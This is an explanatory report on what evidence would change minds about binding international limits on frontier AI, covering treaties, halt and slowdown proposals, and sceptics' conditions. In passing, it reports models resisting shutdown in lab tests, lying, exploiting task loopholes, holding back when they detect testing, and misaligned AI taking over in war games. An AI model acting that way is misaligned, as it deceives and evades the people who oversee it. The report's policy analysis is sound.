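# What Evidence Would Change Minds About International AI Agreements

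## What an international AI regime is and how evidence bears on it

An international AI regime is a standing set of rules between states on developing or using artificial intelligence. It does not require a treaty, inspectors or penalties. The most disputed kind would set binding limits, which are obligations under international law that cap or forbid some AI development. A voluntary pledge to develop AI responsibly is not a binding limit, even if many governments sign it.

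Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips and processing power. Treaty designers are interested in compute because it is physical and concentrated in few places. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, put 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. At several steps of the chip supply chain, one company holds 80% or more of the world market. An agreement among a few governments could therefore cover most frontier development, at least while frontier models still need so much hardware.

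Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will obey instructions. It cited laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Verification here means one state checking that another is keeping an agreement. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but inspectors for an AI agreement might have to establish what a building full of chips has been computing.

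### The range of possible regimes

At the mild end, governments could agree on shared testing standards, which would forbid nothing but would let a laboratory in one country interpret results from another. The United Nations panel described national approaches as fragmented, with no comparable ways of evaluating models. It also noted that developers set their own risk thresholds for holding back a model, without outside checks.

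An incident hotline would require a little more of governments, because they would have to admit embarrassing things to each other. Officials could use it to tell a rival government that a disruption was an accident, or that an AI system had escaped its operators' control, before that government reached its own conclusion. Companies could still train any AI system they wanted.

Caps on training would restrain development itself. States might forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, or permit them only under agreed safety conditions. A country that honoured the cap while its rival cheated would lose ground, so verification matters far more here than for a hotline. A halt on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would go further still. (The US administration uses "Super Intelligence" more broadly, as a name for all AI.) A halt would have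 to hold everywhere that someone could build such a system, and the parties would need to agree on what would justify lifting it.

Proposals for treaties already cover much of this range. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of treaty design by Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, lists a convention to uphold dignity and privacy, strict safety rules for certain kinds of AI development, and global moratoria on particular types of system. They complain that most such proposals neglect design. They prefer a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and procedures and later add specific obligations through further agreements called protocols. States find a vague first step easier to sign. Villalobos and Maas concede that many framework conventions have achieved little, and they would include specific obligations in the first text wherever states already agree.

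A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. It binds only the states that choose to join, and even then it may leave them with no remedy stronger than negotiation if one of them breaks it.

### What exists in December 2026

One treaty specifically about AI is open for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it in September 2024. Parties commit to keeping activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party appoints its own body to oversee compliance and reports periodically to a conference of the parties. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party may withdraw.

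Its exemptions matter more than its duties for anyone interested in frontier AI:

- Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies they must "address" the risks, but may choose between the treaty's own principles and "other appropriate measures".
- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law.
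- National defence falls outside it altogether.
- So does research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations panel, and they train models before releasing them. The convention would therefore barely affect the training of frontier models, even if it were in force.

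The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not in force. Its entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and would then take effect after at least three months.

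Negotiators accepted the treaty's exemptions to secure signatures. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the negotiations partly from interviews. EU officials wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default and to let governments exempt them. American negotiators, who had no domestic law to back such a promise, insisted that companies be exempt by default and that governments choose whether to cover them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The United States did want the treaty to cover national security, partly so that a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services, but the European Commission had no mandate from its member states to agree. Many European governments preferred a widely signed treaty to a demanding one, knowing that the EU's AI Act would bind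 companies in their market anyway.

All other AI arrangements between states are voluntary or consultative. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi. Both the United States and China endorsed it (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), but it contained no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). In July, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The meeting produced a summary by the chairs and a date for the next meeting, in New York in May 2027 (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). The Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses of AI (Digital Watch, *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead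 of Geneva meeting*).

Governments have gone further in assessing the science together. The UN panel is mandated to assess evidence without prescribing policy. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs it, also leads a separate review that began with the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley in England. Its *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. To advise them, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative.

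States have shared assessments and declarations, some talks between Washington and Beijing, and one treaty on AI and human rights that almost no states have ratified. There is no binding international limit on frontier AI development.

### Four questions that evidence can answer

Whether there should be such a limit is really several questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

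1. Is the danger serious?
2. Would an agreement reduce it?
3. Could states agree on it and enforce it?
4. What would it cost?

Someone can think the danger is grave and still oppose a treaty because they expect a rival state to cheat. Another accident will not change that person's mind, but a convincing demonstration of verification might. An opponent who believes that enforcement would work, but that the danger is slight and a treaty would mean losing many medicines and much growth, needs quite different evidence. The easiest question to skip is whether the treaty would reduce the danger. A treaty can be popular, affordable and faithfully kept, and still do nothing about the danger because it leaves out the activity that causes it.

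The Council of Europe negotiations show how one event can raise hopes on one question and lower them on another. When the other governments gave way on private companies, the United States could sign, which should have made an observer more hopeful on the third question, whether states can agree on AI rules at all. But the same concession took most frontier developers out of the treaty's firm obligations, which should have made the observer less hopeful on the second.

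Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and it gives real help to people planning attacks on infrastructure. The danger would look more serious, but enforcement would also look harder, since the United Nations panel judged that developers of such models have almost no ability to prevent misuse. Other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see who is using it. An agreement could not recall the copies already made, though it might still prevent a stronger successor. A ban on open weights would still be a serious loss for many countries, because these models let them keep sensitive data at home and no foreign supplier can cut off their access. A supporter of limits may be right to cite the release as proof of danger, and an opponent may also be right to cite it as proof that limits come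 too late.

### How far an observation should move someone

Once the question is clear, there is a standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should count. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation if the claim is false)

A reader can update a belief by stating it as odds and multiplying those odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a reader might give a 20% chance to the claim that frontier AI poses a serious danger, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. If the reader then learns of an event that is three times likelier if the claim is true, the odds become 3 to 4. That is a probability of 3 out of 7, or about 43%.

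Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose there are 100 situations that look alike so far, and the claim is true in 20 of them. If the event happens in 60% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones, it happens in 12 true cases and 16 false ones. The claim is therefore true in 12 of the 28 cases where the event happens, or 43%. The event raises the claim's probability considerably, from 20% to 43%, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

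People who start with different probabilities can still be far apart after the same event. A sceptic at 5% should move to about 14%, and someone already at 80% should move to 92%. Both have responded correctly if they accept the ratio of three, though their real disagreement is often about that ratio. A second, separate piece of evidence of the same strength would take the reader at 43% to 69%, but ten news stories about the first event would not move the estimate further.

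An event that both sides thought equally likely gives neither a reason to change its mind. People who believe in the danger expect researchers to catch AI models misbehaving in laboratory tests. Many who doubt it expect this too, because researchers design such tests to provoke misbehaviour and would find some even in a harmless model. If the event is 90% likely on either view, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader at 20% stays at 20% even if the test transcript is alarming.

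When two views give somewhat different probabilities for an event, its absence can be more informative than its occurrence. If misbehaviour is 90% likely when the danger is serious and 60% likely when it is not, finding it multiplies the odds of serious danger by 1.5, which raises a reader's estimate from 20% to 27%. Failing to find it after a proper search multiplies those odds by a quarter, which lowers the estimate from 20% to 6%. This requires a search that a dangerous model would probably fail. The United Nations panel reported that models may recognise when someone is testing them and could hold back. That makes a dangerous model more likely to produce a clean result, so the result is weaker evidence of safety.

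The arithmetic applies to each of the four questions separately, and the reader then has to combine the answers. In the open-weight example, using invented numbers, a reader might start with a 20% chance that the danger is real and a 50% chance of an enforceable cap. If the two are independent, there is a 10% chance that the danger is real and a working cap exists to address it. After the release, the reader raises the first figure to 43% and cuts the second to 20%, so the combined chance falls to just under 9%. The reader now thinks the danger is more than twice as likely to be real, but has slightly less reason to work on a cap.

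The probability at which a government should act depends on what it stands to lose by acting and by waiting. The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence for large decisions but may have lost the chance to make them by the time it exists. A government that expects to lose little from a cap might reasonably adopt one at a probability of 20%, while another that expects to give up a decade of medical progress might refuse at 43% without having misread the evidence.

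## What supporters of binding limits say would change their minds

People who want binding limits on frontier AI mostly accept that a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough to act, but they disagree about how long the limits should last and what would justify lifting them. Some have said publicly which observations would change their minds. For others, this has to be inferred from their arguments.

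### The case for limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a full draft agreement and the reasons for it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Their argument starts from the fact that an AI model's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numbers or more that are set during training, and nobody can write a goal into them by hand. Today's models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. MIRI's team thinks the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Because a company that stops alone expects its rivals to carry on, the team concludes that only a rule covering every relevant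 company and government would work.

The argument does not require catastrophe to be certain. "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable," they write, and they note that nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave less. But a lower estimate would not settle the matter. Someone who follows the nuclear comparison and sets the limit a hundred times lower, at 0.1%, would still want limits on AI if the risk were 1%. To bring that person from 10% down to 0.1%, the evidence would have to be about 111 times more likely if the danger is not real than if it is, and a single laboratory result is unlikely to be that strong.

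### The October 2025 statement

The best-known conditions for lifting a ban are in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 70,000 people have signed. The signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and keep control. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signers. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

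Pollsters can measure public support now, years before anyone builds the technology. But the signers set no threshold and did not specify whether a majority of Americans would be enough or whether Indians and Nigerians would also have to agree.

Scientific consensus is harder to observe because nobody is responsible for declaring it. The UN's scientific panel or the review that Bengio leads could report on the state of opinion, but the statement doesn't give either of them that role. A treaty could make the condition measurable by tying it to a repeated survey. For example, governments might agree to keep the ban until the share of researchers who see at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome falls below 5%, from 38% in 2023.

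The two conditions concern safety and consent. The signers did not say what should happen if the ban proves unenforceable or enormously costly, so a signer who learned that a rival state was cheating would find no guidance in the text.

Opponents object that scientists will never reach such a consensus, because some researchers will always dissent and nobody can show that a superintelligence is safe before one is built. If they are right, a ban that can't be lifted before consensus would be permanent. The MIRI draft and a rival plan from the AI Futures Project are more specific about how a ban could end.

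### MIRI's halt

Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

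Scher and colleagues defend the severity of this plan by setting out the assumptions on which they differ from people with milder ones:

- **Waiting is unsafe.** Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once somebody has trained a dangerous one, inspectors would have to police how people use AI as well as how they train it.
- **Limiting chips is not enough.** They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a forbidden 10²⁴ run with an unmonitored 10²² run in a little over four years. They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence.
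- **The halt may need to last decades.** Five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, and they think it easier to shorten a long halt than to extend a short one.
- **AI cannot be relied on to solve alignment.** Early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.
- **Defences will not keep up.** Some AI-assisted weapons, perhaps biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against.

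Events could refute any of these assumptions, though supporters do not state them as conditions for changing their minds. A reliable way to forecast dangerous abilities would remove their main reason for refusing to wait. If AI systems did alignment research that people could check and found sound, a much shorter halt would be easier to defend.

Some supporters suggest that before ending the halt, governments might require a strong alignment field that has been solving its problems for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Leaders could also insist on progress against unemployment or concentrated power. Observers could confirm the controls and the project directly, and the field's record fairly easily. The consensus on methods would still be a judgement, because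 superintelligence does not yet exist.

The drafts differ on who would decide whether to change the training limits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from MIRI's side, would have a new agency's technical staff propose changes and a council of 15 states accept them by simple majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. If all 15 states voted, eight could raise the limits over the objections of both the United States and China. In the November version, the council starts with only those two countries. That is closer to how power is distributed, but it leaves the safety decision to the two governments with the most to gain from going ahead.

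Scher and colleagues also describe how the halt might end without any of its safety conditions being met. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to weigh the risk that the project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues don't say how strong the suspicion would have to be to justify abandoning the agreement.

### The AI Futures Project's slowdown

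The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in disaster. On 9 July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, developers would have reached superintelligence in 2030 if Washington and Beijing had not intervened.

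Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explained the timetable to 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026. The two governments stop AI development for about six months in 2029 while they install monitoring equipment. They then let it continue slowly, without allowing AI systems to speed up AI research in a runaway loop. When AI reaches the level of top human experts, they stop again and use those systems to work on alignment, resuming only once they have solved the relevant problems. Companies must publish how they train frontier models so that outsiders can look for dangers and hidden loyalties.

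The condition for ending the 2029 pause is easy to observe, because governments could check whether the monitoring equipment was ready. The decision to end the later pause is a matter of opinion, and no world regulator would make it. Each country would regulate its own companies, while the others watched and then argued, bargained or threatened. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is for national regulators to approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the early years.

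Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. That is higher than the 10% that MIRI's team calls unacceptable. He defends the plan because he considers every alternative worse. Plan A gives only a 5% to 20% chance that governments will do anything like what it proposes.

Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal failed, everyone could race with far more computing power than before. In the Plan A scenario, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or about 10,000-fold in all.

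*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that if the deal dissolved, the countries would destroy whatever compute they had built after it. China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so each rival could move to seize the other's machines, and each owner would destroy its own first. 80,000 Hours suggested to Kokotajlo that governments might refuse to wreck their economies. He agreed that they might, particularly if they thought the new AI was probably safe.

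Thomas Larsen, another co-author, says he would drop the build-up if secret projects were not a serious threat, or if either verification or the arrangement for destroying compute were unreliable. Engineers can test verification in advance, but nobody can test whether a president would destroy trillions of dollars' worth of data centres until the decision has to be made.

### Halt or slowdown

The AI Futures Project calls a full shutdown of frontier development "Plan S". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's advice on when to prefer it. The project recommends Plan S to anyone who thinks the deal would be stable and that building more capable AI early on would add little to safety, or would add more danger than help. It recommends Plan A to anyone who thinks the deal is unstable and that more capable AI would be safe and useful for research. The project guesses that even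 a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would favour something much more like a shutdown if he came to believe that governments could keep such deals for decades. He would want something faster if he came to believe that no ten-year slowdown could work without simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party.

The evidence on how long such deals last does not clearly favour either camp. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A but is not a listed author, reviewed precedents in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An AI deal that lasted as long as START would give MIRI much of the time it wants, but one as short as the Iran deal would be too brief for Plan A as well, which needs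 about ten years.

Alexander's second reason for not waiting too long is that inspectors would miss a few chips, 1.5% by his estimate. The project's model suggests that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to become decisive. He also worries that a long delay would leave people exposed to nuclear war and pandemics that AI might help prevent. These are reasons to finish within decades, but he writes that he is "wrong about everything" if AI is on course to deliver only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s.

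The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Some ended with the US and China agreeing to shut AI down, usually after a rogue system had already escaped. About ten games started with both governments interested in Plan A, and these went better on average. In roughly two of them, the players capped compute without opening up the research. They learned little about alignment, a new administration lifted the cap, and misaligned AI took over. The games help find ways a plan can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often it would, because the organisers chose the starting point and the players were guessing how leaders behave.

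Some critics think both plans leave too much infrastructure intact. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one critic proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The critic argued that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to revive it. Kokotajlo replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter far more once the rest had been destroyed.

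Another critic objected to Plan A's openness because, if researchers are allowed to publish everything, somebody may publish a method that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. This critic wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge, and Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system was safe. A third participant pointed out that under the critic's proposal, both governments would hold the dangerous method and could each use it in secret.

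The deepest disagreement may be over how much useful safety research people can get from AI that is nearly as capable as they are. Plan A's supporters want to build such systems because they expect them to help with this research. Supporters of a halt expect the builders to mistake a misaligned system for an aligned one before they get any of that help. Many of them would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, for instance through genetic engineering. Kokotajlo doubts that this could raise the whole population's intelligence much in under 30 years.

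The dispute matters less for the next few years than its intensity suggests, because both camps want governments to locate chips, build monitoring equipment and open talks. Some supporters of a halt describe it as Plan A with two or three further steps. A failed test of verification would hurt both plans. Plan A begins with a deal with China, but Kokotajlo has changed his mind after hearing from critics and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first.

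### Could scientists ever agree?

Both plans offer the start of an answer to the objection that consensus is impossible. MIRI's team describes its aim as making superintelligence beneficial "when eventually developed", so it does not intend the halt to be permanent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours how evidence could build up before anyone develops superintelligence. Researchers would first contain expert-level systems with monitors that other companies had trained, and pay teams to try to defeat those monitors. They would then change the training and watch the results until they could explain, in textbook detail, how a model became honest. Those models could help design new kinds of AI whose behaviour people could prove things about.

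This answers the claim that nobody can learn anything about safety in advance, but it does not guarantee an end date. Kokotajlo accepts that there may be no robust solution, in which case Plan A lets governments extend the pause indefinitely. Supporters accept that outcome because they think nobody should build a machine that scientists cannot show to be safe. The ban could therefore last forever, but its terms do not make this inevitable, contrary to what opponents claim.

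MIRI's condition creates a problem. If the hardest failures appear only in very capable systems, years of success with weaker ones would be likely whether or not the methods work on superintelligence. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so that success would be little evidence that the methods work. Kokotajlo shares the UN panel's worry that a model might hide its faults. An explanation of why a method works, or a proof, would be much stronger evidence than a long run of good behaviour. A treaty that defined "consensus" would do well to require such an explanation or proof.

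### If China refuses

In an online discussion, a questioner asked Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whether anything would make him give up on cooperation with China in favor of an "entente" strategy, in which the United States and its allies try to reach human-level AI first. Tegmark didn't name anything that would. He rejected the idea that either country would hold back only because of an agreement. He argued that the US government and the Chinese Communist Party would each lose power if one of their own companies built an AI that nobody could control, so each would stop its own companies out of self-interest. Both would then want to stop everyone else's. He blamed the continuing race on leaders who had not yet understood this and on what he called a disinformation campaign.

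His answer means that most bad news about China would not count against his position, because he can attribute any reckless act to ignorance. But if leaders in Beijing or Washington plainly accepted that they might lose control of AI and raced anyway, his account of their interests would be wrong. Convincing evidence that developers could control such systems would also remove the self-interested reason for accepting limits on which his argument relies.

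The questioner went further, saying that if there were compelling evidence that China was racing with much worse safety plans, the United States would have to try to win or hope that China changed course. But the questioner did not think the evidence was close to that strong. Another participant thought both countries would pause if, and only if, each could confirm that the other had. Somebody replied that a leader who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would have no reason to build it, whatever the rival did. Verification matters most when leaders think the winner of a race might survive.

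### The Red Lines deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, is unusual in setting a deadline. Its organisers asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits that no AI developer or user may cross, and to have them in operation with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent figures have backed the call, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

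As of 5 December 2026, governments have reached no such agreement, and fewer than four weeks remain. Even on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, states have talked for years without adopting the rules that campaigners want. In August 2026, the United Nations and the Red Cross again urged countries to ban some of these weapons and restrict others (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

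Missing the deadline should lower a reader's confidence that states can agree quickly, but not by much, because few people expected them to meet it. Suppose the chance of an agreement by the end of 2026 was 20% if governments can move fast on AI and 2% if they can't. A reader who thought it 50% likely that they can should now think it about 45% likely. The failure is not evidence that the danger is smaller. The organisers warned that AI would become harder to keep under control in the coming years, so by their reasoning the next deadline will be more urgent than this one.

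## What opponents and conditional supporters say would change theirs

Opponents of binding limits have named fewer conditions that would change their minds than supporters have. Some doubt that the danger is near. Others think it may be real but expect any agreement to fail or to give China the lead. Some AI companies say a slowdown would be welcome, or accept that some research should wait, while continuing to compete.

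### People who doubt the danger

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Engineers must turn a new method into products, and people and organisations must then learn to use them, which can take decades. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

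In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. In their view, this gives laws, employers and professions many chances to intervene, so governments need to worry less about how fast the models improve. They also think people can control AI without first solving alignment.

*AI as Normal Technology* opposes drastic limits because rules written for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. AI's worst effects would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. The paper favours resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is catastrophic. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*,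 warns that governments that neglect resilience may have to restrict access to AI anyway, with more drawbacks and less effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor have stated two conditions. In 2025 they agreed that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. By strong AGI they meant systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. This condition is clear, but a government that waited for it would not learn that limits were needed until someone had already built the systems that needed them.

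Their second condition could be met earlier. They wrote in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They also ruled out a disappointing model as a reason to adopt their view and a breakthrough announced tomorrow as a reason to abandon it, because they expect even fast technical progress to have slow effects.

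They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. This prediction is easier to test, since forecasting contests can check it. But if it proved wrong, that would count mainly against their claim that few real-world tasks leave AI much room to surpass people.

### Whether their position has moved

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to AI self-improvement. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called it achievable in the laboratory. He said his framework held "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, made the future unlike the past. In a September 2026 note, he described a fully closed self-improvement loop, with no people in it, as the point where human control can break, and as a better target for regulation than compute thresholds.

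Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan launched a nonprofit whose research agenda puts measuring progress towards self-improvement first (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and want early warning of its effects. But they still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace, and still want resilience at the centre of policy.

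Kapoor and colleagues now take self-improvement more seriously, but they have not changed their view of what would follow from it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the opposing view into three claims: self-improvement is imminent, it will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Kapoor's group now treats the first as a serious possibility. Narayanan denies that the others follow, because some obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, a new medicine can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever its designer is.

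The shift on regulation may matter more than the shift in forecasts. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown, would also forbid a runaway research loop. Narayanan has not called for a treaty, but he and his critics now want regulators to monitor the same activity.

Narayanan's second condition has become harder to apply. In July, he pointed out that "self-improvement" could mean a model that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the ones that work, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search". It could also mean replacing the creativity of the worldwide research community. A company could truthfully announce the first kind without giving him reason to change his view.

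The evidence so far falls between these extremes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

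Salvaggio (2026) noted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. The company was also about to go public. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how strong the finding is.

Other companies' figures look less dramatic. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now independently complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) checks benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can manage against data from real work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

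Narayanan's September note listed a series of steps, none of which guarantees the next: delegating tasks, automating them, automating whole processes, faster progress, self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. If METR is right, Anthropic has reached the fourth step, faster progress. That is some evidence against his expectation that people would remain the bottleneck, but it does not meet his condition for changing his mind.

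Kapoor and colleagues also test AI agents by giving them a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have solved without yet publishing the solution. Expert reviewers then judge the agents' papers, which they rejected in the first round. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve, but they have not said how many acceptances would change their minds.

### What the two camps agreed on

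In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with three authors of *AI 2027*, the disaster scenario. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found almost none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists what they agreed on instead:

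- AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all.
- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
- In 2029, AI may still fail at ordinary errands, such as booking a flight on a standard website.
- Nobody has solved alignment. AI systems will go on being misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, and should not control critical systems.
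- Developers should accept independent audits and publish their safety measures, and governments should watch for rapid AI progress in secret.

The workshop failed to find a dispute because the two camps disagree about what happens after AI automates AI research. Both expect progress to meet bottlenecks for as long as people still do part of the work. *AI 2027* predicts that those bottlenecks will ease once AI research is automated, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world feedback to hold progress back even then. *AI 2027* also places this stage some years away. Its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so even they thought it would probably not arrive before 2029.

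Much early evidence is therefore less useful than it looks. Both camps expect AI to beat experts on most benchmarks, so a record score shouldn't move anyone from one camp to the other. Neither should a misaligned model, because Narayanan and Kapoor already expect misalignment. The camps disagree about whether controls other than alignment can contain it, so Narayanan and Kapoor would learn more from an incident if those controls failed.

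Surprises can be more informative. The joint essay predicted that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to discover new science independently. By June 2026, AI was already solving open mathematical problems, as the MTS Live newsletter observed in *6/4*. Both camps had been too cautious, but the *AI 2027* side had accepted that part of the essay "only barely". Suppose that side had given such results a 30% chance by then and their opponents had given them 15%. The results would be twice as likely on the faster view, so a reader who gave that view a 20% chance should now give it 33%.

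Narayanan could reasonably dispute that ratio. He expects AI to do best on tasks where success is easy to check, and a proof is easier to check than most scientific ideas. By his reasoning, original work in a field where results can't be checked quickly would be much stronger evidence than a proof.

The remaining disagreements are mostly about how the world responds to capable AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, members of the *AI 2027* camp dispute six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Researchers can already check the first claim against adoption figures, but they learn little from testing the second unless the models are capable of defeating the controls. The joint authors said they were working on measures that would show in advance which future was coming.

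### People who doubt an agreement would work

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (Lawfare, 2025), McBride and Thierer argue that the United States has the most to lose from limits on AI because it leads the field. AI inspectors, unlike nuclear inspectors, would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which McBride and Thierer think governments and companies would refuse. They add that countries disagree about what "safe" AI is, and that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake.

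Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who respond to a proposal for a mutual pause by attacking a unilateral one. McBride and Thierer make the better argument that a mutual pause would become unilateral after both sides had signed.

McBride and Thierer state no condition that would change their minds. They support talks between governments but write that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". Their argument about access would be much weaker, though, if tests showed that inspectors could confirm what a data centre was doing without seeing its code.

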